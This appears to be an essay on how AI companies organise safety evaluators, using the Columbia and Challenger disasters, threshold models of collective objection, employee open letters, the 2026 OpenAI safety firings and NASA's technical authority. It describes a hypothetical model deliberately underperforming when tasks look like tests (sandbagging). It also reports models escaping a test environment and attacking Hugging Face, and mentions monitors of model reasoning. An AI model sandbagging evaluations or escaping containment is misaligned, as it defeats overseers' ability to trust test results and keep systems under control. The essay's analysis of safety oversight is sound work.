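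All three requests were based on the same launch film, so they weren't independent signs of damage. By the arithmetic above, seeing them together should have made Ham only a little more worried about the wing. But she would have learned that the people she was relying on for the analysis thought they couldn't do it properly without pictures, whereas a single request could pass for one person's curiosity.

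More of the warning was lost over the next few days. On 24 January the team presented its analysis to a room so full that engineers stood in the hallway. The team emphasised the uncertainties, including that its computer model was designed for debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. An hour later, a manager summarised the briefing aloud to Ham's team, without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but Ham asked whether the damage meant anything worse than replacing tiles. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

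Unfavourable results also reached fewer people than favourable ones. An engineer at another NASA centre simulated landings with two flat tyres, in case heat had damaged the landing gear. He sent the favourable results to a wide group and the worst ones only to his managers and a few selected engineers.

Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Ham had thought nothing could be done even if the wing was damaged, though the investigators later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible. By 27 January the engineers one manager consulted all agreed that the strike didn't threaten the flight, so a poll of their opinions would have supported Ham, even though most of them still wanted pictures.

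The Debris Assessment Team pooled its knowledge fairly well. It brought together NASA staff and two contractors, included a safety representative, and agreed within days on what it needed. But its warnings weakened on the way to the people who could act on them. A central safety team at an AI company could fail in the same way, even if its members pool their knowledge well.

### Structural secrecy

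According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the shuttle Challenger's booster rockets advised against launching below 53°F in 1986, because cold could stop the rubber seals called O-rings from holding back hot gas. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff, and the shuttle disintegrated 73 seconds later with seven people on board.

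The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the Challenger disaster, using interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she calls it "mistake, not misconduct", rejecting many people's conclusion that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. She agrees that the schedule mattered, but thinks it shaped how both managers and engineers judged the risk, rather than leading managers to break rules they understood.

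The boosters had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, the engineers found what looked like a local cause, fixed it and recommended flying again. The next few flights were usually fine. Then something slightly different happened, and the engineers judged it against a record that now included the earlier damage. Their position was like that of the five evaluators, except that their warning signs arrived years apart. The engineers knew about all the signs but explained each one separately, so they were never alarmed by the signs as a whole.

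NASA also had a four-level review before every flight, which was open to all and meant to be adversarial. In *System Effects*, Vaughan attributes its failure to what she calls structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure and its dependence on others for information hide how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight, without anyone having to conceal anything. Everyone at the agency knew that the seals were eroding, but senior reviewers depended on the booster group for the tests and analysis, and the booster group had concluded that the erosion was acceptable. Each level received that conclusion with its supporting evidence and approved it.

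The safety staff couldn't correct this. NASA's internal safety office couldn't run its own tests, and an outside panel visited too rarely to notice a problem that the engineers didn't consider serious. Even if told about the erosion, neither group could judge it independently.

Vaughan applies the same explanation to Columbia, where NASA had got used to foam hitting the shuttle. This isn't a fully independent test of her theory, because she worked on the staff of the board that investigated the accident. Two disasters at one agency also can't show how often such reviews succeed. She notes that NASA did stop flights to fix plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct. The system seems to have failed on ambiguous problems, and most of what AI evaluators find is ambiguous.

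### Three subjects and one head of safety

AI companies also divide work on different dangers, and may assign biology, hacking and AI self-improvement to different people. The complaint about OpenAI's Preparedness work was that, because of this division, no single team could see all the risks together any longer. OpenAI responded that the leads for each subject all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

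Splitting safety work between teams probably does little harm for much of that work. Whether a model can design a pathogen has little to do with whether it can steal a password, and each question needs its own experts.

The trouble comes with faults that affect several subjects. For example, a biology tester might find that the new model does worse than the old one on an easy task. A cyber tester might find a remark in the model's working notes that the task looks like a test. The person studying self-improvement might find that the model does better when a task resembles ordinary office work. Each of them could reasonably put the result down to chance. Together, the results suggest that the model may be underperforming on purpose when a task looks like a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If so, the company can't trust the reassuring scores in any of the three subjects.

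Real incidents can also involve more than one specialty. Constantin recounts that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment before attacking Hugging Face. A cyber specialist might study how skilful the attack was, while a colleague who works on autonomy might care more about the escape. The company needs both analyses, and someone to notice if they conflict.

OpenAI's reply answers the literal complaint. If the leads report to Jain, she receives information from all three subjects, and so does the Safety Advisory Group when it reviews a launch. Jain is also better placed than Ham was. She shouldn't have to call around to find out which team wants a test, because the people who would know work for her.

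But NASA's senior reviewers received reports on everything as well. What Jain learns depends on what the leads send her. If all three tell her that the model is below the danger threshold, the odd results stay in their separate teams. She is like the manager who phoned five evaluators and heard "no" from each. She could ask for the raw results, but she runs the rest of the safety organisation too and can't read every transcript.

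OpenAI's original plan gave the old team the job of gathering recommendations from other safety teams, which partly supports the critics, who tend to assume that it combined warnings better. But nothing public shows how well it connected findings from different subjects, and the hidden-profile experiments give no reason to think that colleagues do so automatically.

Whether the change made things worse therefore depends on details that OpenAI hasn't published, such as whether the subject leads see each other's raw results, whether anyone has time set aside to look for connections, and whether that person can order a new test. If all three are true, losing a separate team probably does little harm. If the leads only send conclusions upwards, the critics are right about the danger, even though they are wrong that nobody receives all the information.

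### What sharing costs

Despite these risks, a company has decent reasons not to show everything to all its safety staff. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post about why AI companies leave some of their safety work unpublished, lists several that also apply to some extent inside a company. A description of how to defeat a model's safeguards is useful to anyone who wants to misuse the model. Early results are easy to misread and can cause a false alarm, and writing up a finding properly takes time. The post openly speculates about companies' motives and is about publication rather than internal sharing, so it can't show how often these concerns lead to information being withheld from colleagues.

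If 200 people can read about an unreleased model's weaknesses, one careless or angry person can leak them to the press, and the company will probably then restrict access for everyone. Biological findings are more dangerous to leak, because a detailed test report might contain the instructions that the company is trying to keep from its users.

Restricting access to information also has dangers. Columbia's managers didn't want pictures partly because earlier ones hadn't been very sharp. Nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the security clearance needed to know what the military's cameras could do, and nobody tried to find out how good the pictures would be.

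A company can often share the outline of a finding without its dangerous details. The biology tester in the sandbagging example could report that the model did worse than its predecessor on a task that should be easy for it, without naming the pathogen she asked about. That would be enough for the cyber tester to recognise the pattern.

Sharing warnings also takes time. If 40 safety staff each write a weekly note that takes ten minutes to read, each of them would spend six and a half hours a week reading the others' notes. The company could instead pay one person to read all 40 and circulate a single page. That saves most of the time, but the page is another summary, and its writer may leave out a strange result that someone on another team needed. It would be wise to let people look up the original notes and to have the writer list unexplained results, even if they seem unimportant.

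A close-knit safety group can also overestimate a danger by counting one warning several times. Suppose one evaluator runs a faulty test and mentions the result to four friends in the group. Each of them repeats it in her own words, and the group comes to believe it has five separate warnings. It estimates a 63 per cent chance of danger, when the evidence supports at most 9.5 per cent, and demands a delay. A few episodes like this would give product managers a fair reason to discount the group's next warning.

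Scattered staff are less prone to this error because they have fewer chances to repeat each other's worries. A central team can guard against it by having each member write down an estimate, and the test it is based on, before the discussion. If all five estimates are based on the same test, someone should rerun it before the group asks for a delay.

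## How employees acting together gain leverage over a release

Ten evaluators may all conclude from the same test results that an assistant isn't ready, yet let the launch go ahead without objecting because they haven't agreed to press management together. One objector is much easier to punish or ignore than ten, so each evaluator has to guess whether the others will object too.

### Waiting for someone else to speak

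The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this problem in 1978. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will join in. His best-known example is a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes and other collective behavior too.

Suppose the ten evaluators have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a threshold is the number of colleagues who must object before that evaluator will. The evaluator with a threshold of 0 objects regardless of what the others do. Her objection is enough for the colleague with a threshold of 1, their two objections are enough for the colleague with a threshold of 2, and the chain continues until all ten have objected.

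Now the company moves the ten people into two product teams that have no contact with each other. One team gets the people with thresholds of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The person with a threshold of 0 objects as before, but the next person on her team needs to hear two objections and has heard only one. The other team has thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so nobody there will go first, and only one person objects instead of ten.

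The company could instead group people by temperament, putting those with thresholds of 0 to 4 on one team and those with thresholds of 5 to 9 on the other. All five people on the bold team would then speak, and all five on the cautious team would stay silent.

| Arrangement of the ten evaluators | Number who speak |
|---|---|
| All ten can see each other | 10 |
| Two teams, with thresholds 0–4 and 5–9 | 5 |
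| Two teams of five drawn by lot | 1.7 on average |
| Two teams, with thresholds 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 |
| All ten can see each other, but the person with a threshold of 1 now has a threshold of 2 | 1 |

Each person's opinion of the assistant is the same in these arrangements. But a manager who hears one objection might conclude that the other nine people are content, when all ten are worried.

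Scattering people does so much damage because it separates those who would speak early from those who would follow them. Grouping like-minded people together lets some of them still follow one another, but it leaves the cautious people with nobody to follow. Management may also discount the five who speak, since they are probably the people who always worry. It would find an objection from someone with a threshold of 9 harder to dismiss.

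If the teams are divided by temperament, the cautious team only needs to hear that five people have objected. The person with a threshold of 5 then joins them, and the other four follow. If temperaments are scattered across the teams, both teams need to hear from each other. When news travels only from the first team to the second, just one more person speaks.

The last row of the table shows how fragile the result is. Making one person slightly more cautious removes nine objections. Granovetter drew the same lesson from two imaginary crowds of 100 people that differed by one person. One crowd riots, while in the other one troublemaker breaks a window and everyone else looks on. An observer would think the crowds had very different characters.

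Real thresholds are more complicated than those in the model. Three people might all be willing to go first, which makes the chain less likely to break, and an objection from a respected engineer might count for more than five from new recruits. Nobody has measured any of this at an AI company, where people may also stay silent because they disagree about the danger or would rather raise it privately. The model applies equally to mistaken worries.

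An organiser can make the chain less fragile by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only when there are enough. Each of the ten can then promise to sign if a certain number of others do. In the fragile case, all ten would sign, because none needs more than nine others to sign. But they have to trust whoever keeps the list, which is easier if safety staff already know people on other teams.

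TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a 2026 protest against government pressure on AI companies to relax their limits on military uses. The signatories wrote that officials wanted each company to fear that the others would give in, and that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

### The threat to leave

Employees can also gain leverage from the possibility that they will leave, as the economist Albert Hirschman explained in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He called leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining to it "voice". Managers take a complaint more seriously if they think the person might leave and would be hard to replace. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, although loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to argue.

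An evaluator with an offer from a rival company can refuse to sign a safety report and expect to be listened to, because she could leave. Once she resigns, she can't attend the launch meeting. If she was the only one in a group of ten willing to object before anyone else did, the other nine will now wait for each other and nobody will object.

A joint threat to leave can give employees more leverage than the same threats made separately. If one of twenty specialists resigns, the other nineteen can train her replacement, but if fifteen resign together, the company loses most of the people who know how its tests work. Specialists on a central team could organise a joint threat more easily than embedded evaluators who have never met. But a reckless company might launch without its safety staff. It could hardly launch without the engineers who keep the product running, and embedded staff are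 more likely to know those engineers.

Employees' threat to leave is credible because their skills are scarce. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, although the number had since grown. Standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. California, where many of them work, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Even so, the commentary accepts that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone, because executives control the budgets.

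This kind of scarcity helps the people who build models more than the people who test medical conversations. It may also be shrinking, and a company that can build its next model with fewer people needs the consent of fewer employees. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were already writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase.

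Publicity is the other main source of leverage, since a company cares what customers, recruits and regulators think of it. It works best when outsiders can grasp the complaint quickly. A fault that appears after forty messages in a small percentage of test conversations is harder to explain to them than "Google is helping to analyse drone footage".

### What employee letters changed

The drone complaint concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse the footage. About 4,000 Google employees, out of roughly 85,000, signed a letter in 2018 asking the chief executive to cancel the company's work on it and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and published principles that excluded AI weapons but allowed other military work.

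The protest achieved its main aim with the support of about one employee in twenty. But the contract was small for Google, so giving it up cost the company little, and Google removed its pledge on weapons from the principles in February 2025.

OpenAI's staff won a much bigger dispute in November 2023. The directors had removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned within days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

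Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so the staff had little to lose by leaving, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. The signatures also came quickly and visibly, as expected in a threshold chain. But many employees also had a financial reason to sign, because they expected to sell shares and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt.

The staff used their leverage against the directors, who had the strongest formal power to restrain the company. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety hadn't caused the dismissal, so the outcome was not simply a defeat for safety. But employees acting together don't necessarily favour caution. If a future board wanted to stop a launch that most employees had worked on and would profit from, they might well oppose the board.

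The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 was much smaller. Eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed it, six of the 13 anonymously. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they wanted protection from retaliation for sharing concerns about serious risks. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to provide an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure as a last resort.

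OpenAI had released most former employees from such agreements a few weeks earlier, after press reports about them. It published a policy on raising concerns later that year, and California passed a law in 2025 that protects some AI employees who report dangers. The letter probably helped draw attention to the subject, but other people were pressing for the same changes. No company made a general commitment to let staff take confidential information to the public as a last resort.

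The largest of the recent letters is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. An early version had 1,171 signatories from several companies, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

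thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a count by Andrew Trask based on LinkedIn's figures for the size of each company. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The total was about 4 per cent, close to the share of Google's staff who protested against Project Maven.

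The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, which must have made signing feel much safer for junior staff. It also makes the letter weak evidence that employees can change management's decisions, because much of management had already agreed. The request was addressed to someone else, and both companies endorsed it.

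Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, complained that the petition's wording played down the danger. thezvi would also have gone further, but thought the organisers had said about as much as they could while keeping so many prominent signatories. Any large petition involves this trade-off between making a stronger demand and keeping signatories. A demand to cancel a particular launch would be far more useful to an evaluator with two weeks left, but it would lose most of the signatories.

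The statement's effects are hard to separate from those of the attack itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a modest reason for signing. He said the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In the threshold model, such common knowledge is useful even if nobody does anything else right away, because everyone can now see who would go along.

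None of these letters asked a company to hold back a particular model, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any public petition. Most people who signed the large letters weren't safety staff. That is obvious for the 2018 and 2023 letters and very probably true of the pacing statement, whose signatories included chief scientists, a strategy chief and the creator of Anthropic's coding tool. Safety staff may have started some of these conversations, but a safety team so separate that it has no friends in product or research will struggle to gather that many signatures.

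Two OpenAI employees tried to change how the company tested models before release, without such numbers behind them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that cites the New York Times on the episode. Months before the Hugging Face attack, the two told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. In late October, OpenAI ran its new monitors over the records of the attack, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The employees' warning looks right in hindsight, but we can't tell from a third-hand account how clearly they put it or how many others agreed.

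### The October 2026 dismissals

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement popularised.

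OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its public statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

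OpenAI also denied retaliating against the three safety researchers it fired. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The three gave a different account in posts and in their open letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two advisory groups. Korbak wrote that the company had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been seeking agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to Korbak and colleagues,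 he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang's case was about an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking details of OpenAI's model designs to the press.

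In October, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had also examined the Hugging Face attack. The researchers insist they never gave confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company.

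Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. It has decent reasons to keep model designs secret, since a rival could use them. Disappearing messages also make it hard for a company to check what its staff have shared, but an innocent person might use them to talk candidly about safety. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company could find a genuine breach and punish it more harshly when the person responsible has been inconvenient.

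The letter's claim about a chilling effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. Korbak and colleagues argue that if people can now be dismissed for conduct that was normal last month, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". In the threshold model, a small increase in everyone's caution can silence the whole group. If each of the ten evaluators needs one more colleague to speak first than before, even the boldest waits for someone else, and nobody speaks even when all ten can see each other.

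There is little direct evidence that this happened. The people who reported the fear had just lost their jobs and were defending their own conduct, and nobody has published a survey of those who stayed. Some employees may have concluded only that they should keep technical documents off their phones, a harmless lesson. Still, OpenAI could reduce the fear, without conceding anything about the dismissals, by writing down exactly what staff may discuss with outside safety groups. The letter asked for this, and the memo said OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

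The dispute is also relevant to where a company should place its safety staff. All three worked on safety and alignment teams, and Korbak wrote that the head of safety was in the meeting where he lost his job. Working outside a product manager's control didn't protect them from the company. The head of a central team still has to enforce the employer's rules, and may sometimes agree with them.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the firings. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three fired employees had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. The letter came four weeks too late to save the employees' jobs, but it put pressure on OpenAI that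 staff could not have gained from any reorganisation.

### Resigning in public

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the same week that the dismissals became public and explained why in The Atlantic. He described his former colleagues as people who "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but he thought OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

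That is a criticism of how the work is organised, not of anyone's character. Robinson accepted that OpenAI had done well by trial and error, but argued that the inevitable failures of this approach get more serious as the technology becomes more capable. He gave the example of OpenAI's own tests, in which it hadn't kept its AI under control. He wrote that AI companies should learn from nuclear power stations, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

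The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear operator runs much the same reactor for decades and knows most of the ways it can fail, whereas an AI company changes its models every few months and discovers some of their faults only in use. OpenAI's case for releasing systems gradually depends on this difference. But a backup can be useful even if nobody predicted the exact fault. For example, a test environment with two independent barriers may still contain a model that finds an unexpected way through one of them. In a company with such backups, a safe launch would also depend less on whether one evaluator is brave enough to speak up.

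OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It had reasons to do all this before Robinson left, so little of it can be credited to his resignation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described him as one of a growing number of employees raising alarms. His decision probably helped the others to be heard, but it also meant he could not contribute to OpenAI's next launch report.

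### What the law protects

American employers can generally fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an evaluator's protection depends on which reasons the law forbids. California law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there.

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an evaluator who sees her company skip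 a test promised in its framework can report a specific breach.

An older California law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a law or regulation, but it doesn't help much when a real danger is legal.

Federal labour law protects most employees who aren't supervisors when they act together over their pay and working conditions, even without a union. Evaluators could therefore discuss whether managers punish people who object, or complain jointly that they have two weeks to do two months of testing. The law is less likely to protect a discussion purely about harm to users. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because their concern was for the residents rather than their own working conditions.

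The table assumes that an evaluator's job includes assessing catastrophic risks.

| Whom she tells | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Dangerous medical advice that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| The state attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Probably not protected |
| Her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Probably not protected |
| A friend on another team without that authority | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless they are also discussing working conditions |
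| An outside safety group or a journalist | Generally not protected | Generally not protected |

Only the last row matters for the October dismissals. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, told readers on social media that existing law doesn't protect disclosures to private third parties or the press. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that the law probably shouldn't, though he declined to judge whether the firings were right. A company would find it hard to keep secrets if any employee could decide which outsiders deserved to know them. The signatories of the 2024 letter would answer that employees should still be able to go outside the company when every internal route has failed. Korbak's situation is different because he says OpenAI had made talking to METR part of his job.

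Even protected employees may struggle to prove why they lost their jobs. Under SB 53, an employee first has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is demanding, but a documented breach of confidentiality rules might meet it.

The law gives the least protection to the conversations that safety staff spread across product teams most need to have. Suppose the evaluator who found nine dangerous answers about blood thinners sends them to a friend who tests the companionship feature. The fault is far below SB 53's catastrophic level, the friend may have no authority to investigate it, and they are discussing patients rather than their own working conditions. Few companies would punish the evaluator for sending the message, but no law clearly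 forbids it. On a central team, the friend would be more likely to have authority to investigate, which would help if the danger were catastrophic. For ordinary faults, both employees depend on company policy. A written rule allowing safety staff to share findings across teams would give them more confidence than the prospect of a lawsuit, which might win the evaluator back pay but only long after the assistant's release.

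## What independent safety functions achieved in spaceflight, oil and banking

An AI company could give its safety staff their own chain of command and the power to delay a release. This would help an evaluator with two weeks left before a launch more directly than petitions and whistleblower laws, which do little for her at that stage. Space agencies, oil companies and banks have all tried some version of this arrangement, usually after a disaster.

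### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the safety personnel on the mission's main teams as "largely silent" in the days before the shuttle broke up. The board had expected to find safety staff deeply involved at every level of shuttle management.

The board put much of the blame on how safety work was funded. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so its budget helped determine how much safety work was done, and the safety experts depended for their livelihood on the programme they were checking. They also couldn't run detailed analyses of their own, so they could only approve the conclusions of the programme's engineers or argue against them in meetings where the engineers nearly always had more information. One official at the Johnson Space Center ran the centre's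 shuttle safety division, managed safety for the shuttle programme and represented NASA headquarters at important reviews. He therefore assessed his own work when he led headquarters' safety review before each launch.

NASA had faced the same criticism after the Challenger disaster in 1986, when a presidential commission told it to set up a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but gave its head no such authority, and left most safety staff dependent on the programmes for funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that most of NASA's safety managers believed central funding would make them independent. NASA still didn't introduce it. There was some logic to this, because NASA held programme managers responsible for safety and so let them organise their safety staff as they saw fit.

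The board wanted headquarters to command and fund the shuttle's safety staff. It also proposed an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. At the time, waivers of those requirements were controlled by the programme's managers, who also had to meet a schedule and a budget. Of the shuttle's 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the vehicle and its crew, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. Under the proposal, only the new authority could grant a waiver. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch.

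Owning the requirements gives an objector more power than a veto does, because the objector can refuse to waive a requirement until the programme shows that the flight is safe. Someone with a veto has to argue that the flight is too dangerous, which Columbia's engineers couldn't do without the pictures they had asked for.

The board took the idea partly from the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes and from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force. The Navy had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The expendable rockets that Aerospace verified had a 2.9 per cent probability of failure, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. Independent checks alone can't explain these good records, because the Navy also trains its people relentlessly and keeps its reactor chief in post for at least eight years, and the two groups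 of rockets presumably differed in more than who checked them. The board also chose these organisations because they had done well, so its comparison doesn't include any independent safety function that failed.

### How NASA built and rebuilt its technical authority

NASA had its technical authority in place by the spring of 2005. The chief engineer gave "warrants" to individual experts, each responsible for a system such as the orbiter or for an engineering discipline. A warrant holder had as much authority as the programme manager, but only on matters of human safety, and headquarters settled disputes between them. A central pool paid for the warrant holders' work.

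In Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), Wayne Hale praised the warrant holders' "serious independent engineering evaluation." Hale had tried to get pictures of Columbia and by then chaired the mission management team. The magazine also reported private complaints about how long the evaluation of the next flight was taking.

NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help assess the new system. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, describe a computer model of the shuttle programme that includes its budgets, workloads, launch pressure and the prestige of the technical authority. They ran it 200 times, varying the authority's features by up to 30 per cent. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, it quickly gained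 credibility and then lost it, and serious accidents became frequent. This decline could start when overloaded experts investigated less thoroughly.

The three-quarters figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it is not a forecast. The model is more useful for suggesting which warning signs to watch. Waivers pile up noticeably only once risk is already rising fast, whereas trouble recruiting the best engineers to the authority should show up earlier. Dulac and colleagues also noticed that warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", engineers who gathered much of the holders' information but also worked on the projects and felt pressure over budgets and deadlines. This made the authority less independent than its organisation chart suggested.

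NASA didn't keep the warrants long enough to test the prediction. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres and gave each project a chief engineer. These engineers still had a separate chain of command from the programme manager, and the two chains met only at the administrator's office. But the people who controlled the requirements now worked much closer to the hardware.

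The new arrangement was publicly tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, so he was risking the vehicle more than the astronauts, and that waiting would crowd later flights before the shuttle's planned retirement. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but accepted the decision because the crew could stay on the station. Discovery flew safely in July.

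The safety staff lost that argument, and a safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But unlike in the Columbia case, the person making the decision heard the objection directly from the people who held it, and he had to explain in public why he was going ahead. An independent safety function may achieve this more often than it stops a launch.

NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in the loss of the shuttle, and at that rate there was about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights with no improvement at all. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so any improvement could have come from those changes instead.

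The separation later eroded. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) describes officials who oversaw engineering or safety for NASA's new deep-space rocket and capsule while also holding programme jobs that involved managing resources. GAO warned that cost and schedule pressure could impair their independence, much as it had before the Columbia accident. NASA replied that the arrangement was well understood and had worked, but it separated the engineering roles in February 2018 and the safety roles in March 2019. Separation can erode even when nobody opposes independence, because it's usually cheaper for one person to do both jobs.

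NASA has ended up with a mix of separation and integration. Its chief engineer's web page describes an authority that passes from the administrator through the heads of engineering, safety and medicine to the centre directors, who delegate it further. A briefing hosted by the National Academies adds that the people who hold this authority work within programmes but get their funding from outside them.

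### Cold water and an empty gun

David Woods, who studies how people manage complex and dangerous systems, advised the Columbia board. Congressional staff later asked him how to design a safety organisation that would do what the board wanted. Woods (2012) answers with four requirements in *How to design a safety organization*.

A safety organisation has to be independent enough to challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk, which requires its own funding and a leader from outside the normal chain of command. It has to be involved in everyday decisions, such as granting waivers and judging whether a system is ready. It has to be informed about how people really do the work, which may differ from the written procedures. And it has to be informative, able to tell managers where the organisation is weak and what to do about it.

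Woods acknowledges that these requirements conflict. Independence makes involvement harder because managers rarely like having their assumptions questioned. They can leave the safety unit out of real decisions and keep it busy counting things that don't matter. The unit then knows less about the work, its objections get vaguer, and managers have a better excuse for ignoring it. Giving the unit a place among senior managers can make this worse by leaving it "quite disconnected from operations".

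The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. It also found that system safety engineering was cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. Moving safety staff further from the programme would have fixed only the financial dependence.

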